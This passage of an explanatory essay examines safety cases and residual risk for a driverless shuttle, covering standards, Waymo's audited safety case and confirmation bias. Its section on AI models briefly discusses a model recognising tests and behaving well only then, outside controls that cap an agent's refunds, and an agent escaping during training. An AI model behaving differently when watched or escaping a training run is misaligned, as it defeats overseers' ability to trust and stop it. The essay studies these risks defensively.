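Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini compare two extremes. A car for sale to millions of people has to cope with almost any road, and its fleet can grow faster than evidence about it accumulates. A driverless truck in a mine does a limited job in a closed area, so its operator can build up experience slowly. Like the truck, the shuttle has a fixed route and a small fleet, but it runs among the public.

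Passengers can read a notice and decide not to board, but a pedestrian crossing the road can't easily opt out. Both take the risk that the assessor's initial belief is wrong. If the shuttle actually causes 15 injuries per million trips, which the earlier record can't exclude, the first stage has a 56% chance of injuring somebody. Later passengers benefit from the evidence without having taken that risk. The town could make the arrangement fairer by publishing the accepted risk, paying injured people without a dispute over fault, and consulting residents along the route as well as passengers.

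The town could also limit the harm, for example by lowering the speed or keeping an attendant on board at first. But an attendant who prevents injuries makes the record harder to interpret, and a slower shuttle provides less evidence about a faster one. The town should also agree in advance on what ends a stage. A single injury would break the clean record that the next stage depends on, and a serious near-miss might be a good reason to stop before anybody is hurt. Without such a rule, a manufacturer that has already bought more shuttles will be under pressure to explain away a bad event.

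Each extension assumes that the shuttle and its surroundings stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence from an old route can add to confidence on a new one. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of the old route and 9% of the new one. This difference is the paper's basis for 90% confidence that the vehicle is no less safe on the new route. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, confidence that the vehicle meets the required rate is 84.4% without earlier experience and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old route. Further scenarios from the old route would add little. The lower share of difficult scenarios also only partly supports the 90% figure, because the new route may contain a difficulty that the vehicle has never encountered.

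### What the standards require

The safety standards and guidance for driverless vehicles describe how to argue about residual risk and generally leave the acceptable amount to others.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, which it requires to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" (quoted in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, 2023). Users of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise when no component is broken, set an acceptance criterion for what level of risk is reasonable and a validation target, the value that testing must reach to show they have met the criterion. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to components that use machine learning. SACE, guidance from safety researchers at the University of York on assuring autonomous systems in complex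 environments, includes templates for the safety argument.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, the procedures a company uses to find and control risks. UN News (2026) adds that these systems must be audited and cover the vehicle's whole life, and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a Japanese official explained that the drafts relied more on these elements and on in-service monitoring than on tests with strict pass marks.

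| Document | What it asks for on residual risk | Who chooses the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case that developers update from experience in service | The developer, in the safety case |
| ISO 21448 | Evidence that the risk from known and unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criteria | The developer, with reasons |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument that errors in AI components do not make the vehicle unreasonably dangerous | The developer, from the vehicle's safety requirements |
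| SACE | A safety case for the whole system, including what happens outside its intended conditions | The developer and those who accept the case |
| UN rules | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent and careful human's | The approving authority, when it judges the case |

The UN rules come in two forms. The UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and covers passenger vehicles such as the shuttle. The global technical regulation is for parties to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, and Sidley notes that each party must implement it through its own rules. The UN rules probably don't bind manufacturers yet, since one official said they would start in January 2027.

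These documents don't fix a required level of confidence either. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues complained in 2011 that IEC 61508 set failure rates without stating how confident anyone had to be that a system met them. Members of a British advisory group had suggested requiring assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", alongside the existing British rule that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, but nobody had taken up the suggestion by then.

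### Unreasonable risk and the human driver

The draft UN regulation made freedom from unreasonable risk and the comparison with a human driver separate requirements, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. A vehicle can therefore meet one requirement but not the other.

The human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles equals about 7 per million trips round the shuttle's loop. A shuttle that causes five per million trips would be safer than that benchmark. The town might still find its risk unreasonable, because the target is five times lower and a slow bus on the same route might already achieve it. The test in the UN text is also comparison with competent and careful drivers, not average ones. If competent and careful drivers would cause only 3.5 such crashes per million trips, the shuttle would fail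 that test despite being safer than the average driver.

A low average can also hide an unreasonable risk, as with the shuttle that met its injury target while illegally passing school buses. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can measure how often the shuttle illegally passes a school bus, but they can't determine from a crash rate whether the public has to tolerate it.

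### Waymo's safety case and its audit

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo published the method behind the company's safety case in 2023. The case's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. They divide hazards into architectural ones, such as a blind spot left by sensor placement; behavioural ones, such as driving too close to a cyclist; and those of the service around the car, such as somebody tampering with it. The case covers the whole driverless ride service, including the remote workers who respond to queries from the cars.

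For behavioural hazards, Waymo classifies its acceptance criteria in five ways:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the criterion concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car is working normally or with a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or only to averages

The scheme has a cell for the school-bus violations. The car started the conflict, no part was broken, and the criterion would concern obeying the law in a single event. An average injury rate would belong in a different cell, so a good result there couldn't make up for a gap in this one. But the classification helps only if somebody writes a criterion for the cell and tests the car against it. Favarò and colleagues describe their work as a methods paper, and it doesn't include the safety case itself, so outsiders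 can't tell from it whether Waymo had a criterion for stopped school buses before the fault appeared.

Waymo also reviews the credibility of the case by checking whether the argument supports the top claim, whether each piece of evidence is trustworthy, and whether the company has put its stated methods into practice. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the process depends on compiling a sufficiently complete list of hazards.

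*Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs* (Waymo, 2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, choosing evidence and managing its safety case, and interviewed staff to check that they follow them. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the safety case programme meets ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases, and an industry guide to assessing them. TÜV SÜD also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance workers and found that their training and practices met industry guidance.

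Waymo published its account of the audit in November 2025. Two months later, a remote worker's wrong answer sent a car past a stopped school bus in Austin. Well-trained people make mistakes, so one mistake doesn't show that the audit was wrong. But the audit, as Waymo describes it, assessed procedures and didn't measure how often remote workers answer incorrectly. If the shuttle's remote staff answer 1,000 questions a year with a 1% error rate, they will give about ten wrong answers, even if they all follow the procedure. The safety case would need the staff's actual error rate and a limit on what the shuttle may do after a wrong answer.

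An audit of procedures is still useful because it gives a reason to believe that the company's evidence is complete and properly recorded. For the shuttle, an audit would support the assumption that every injury appears in the record, but it wouldn't lower the statistical bound of 15 injuries per million trips.

### Safety cases for AI models

Developers and researchers have begun to apply the same approach to general-purpose AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders the foundations of this work and defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A language model can serve thousands of purposes, so a single safety case for the model alone would have to cover contexts that its developer can't list.

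*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) addresses this by placing the model's new hazards within a safety case for the whole system, which covers the technology and the people and organisations around the model. For the agent that answers the shuttle passengers' messages, the safety case would include the payment system, the staff who review refunds and the patients who depend on the agent's bookings.

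*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) groups the possible arguments for safety into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. If the model recognises tests as tests, its good behaviour in them is weak support for the claim that it would behave well. The argument from outside controls depends less on the model's intentions.

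Controls limit the harm if the operator's confidence in the agent is misplaced. Suppose the operator is 90% confident that the agent pays at most one wrong refund in 100,000 messages. The other 10% covers every worse rate, up to a wrong refund on every message. If a conventional program limits the agent to 20 refunds a day of at most £10 each, the operator can't lose more than £200 a day through refunds, whatever the model does. Engineers can verify that program by reading it. The limit covers only refunds, so cancelled hospital rides would need a separate control, such as staff approval.

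A developer may also need a safety case before a model is finished, because an agent that uses tools during training can already affect the outside world. The developer can't yet test the finished model, and the current one keeps changing. The case would therefore have to depend mostly on what the model can reach, how quickly staff would notice an escape and whether they can stop the run in time.

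### Confirmation bias and false precision

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases on the ground that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues accept that safety cases naturally tend towards this bias and give it as one reason for publishing their method.

The best-known example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed it was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying. He concluded that a careful analysis would have found the dangers that led to the fire. The shuttle's 200,000 clean trips could have the same effect if its engineers start to regard open objections as formalities.

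Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to counter the bias by requiring the assessor to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The assessor must then refute each one, change the system or the argument, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. By that standard, the shuttle's 50 stops for the test-track dummy are no evidence that it detects people, because it would have stopped just as often if it had learned to recognise the yellow frame instead.

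Looking for defeaters doesn't remove the bias if only the manufacturer's staff look for them. The town could pay an independent team to argue that the shuttle is unsafe. That team would have the opposite incentive, and its objections would go into the case whether or not the manufacturer agreed with them. Even so, nobody can list every possible objection, just as nobody can list every traffic situation.

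Another complaint is false precision, because a figure such as "99.91% confidence" looks like a measurement but may be one expert's opinion. In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible results. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that experts are very poor at judging extreme probabilities.

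Bloomfield and Rushby propose checking first that the argument is logically sound and that no serious defeater is open, and only then attaching probabilities to it. A rough number can still be useful for comparing ways to reduce risk. With a ceiling of one injury in 1,000 trips, making the shuttle's claim ten times stricter reduces the worst case only from 51 to 50 injuries per million trips, while reducing the doubt from 5% to 1% brings it down to 11. Reducing the doubt would still be the better option if the doubt were actually 3% or 8%.

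Simon Burton, an automotive safety specialist, attributes much of the doubt to complexity. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) argue that combining AI with automation in an open environment makes the assurance process itself uncertain. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) separate doubts about the assumed context, the evidence, and the inference from one to the other. They conclude that both qualitative arguments and quantitative evidence are needed, and that developers have to keep refining the argument after release.

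Each of these doubts about the shuttle requires different work. More trips would strengthen the evidence but wouldn't show that passengers and pedestrians will behave the same way next year. A yearly count of step-outs would test that assumption about the context. If the yellow frame explains the shuttle's stops, the inference is wrong, and the engineers have to change the test before they repeat it.
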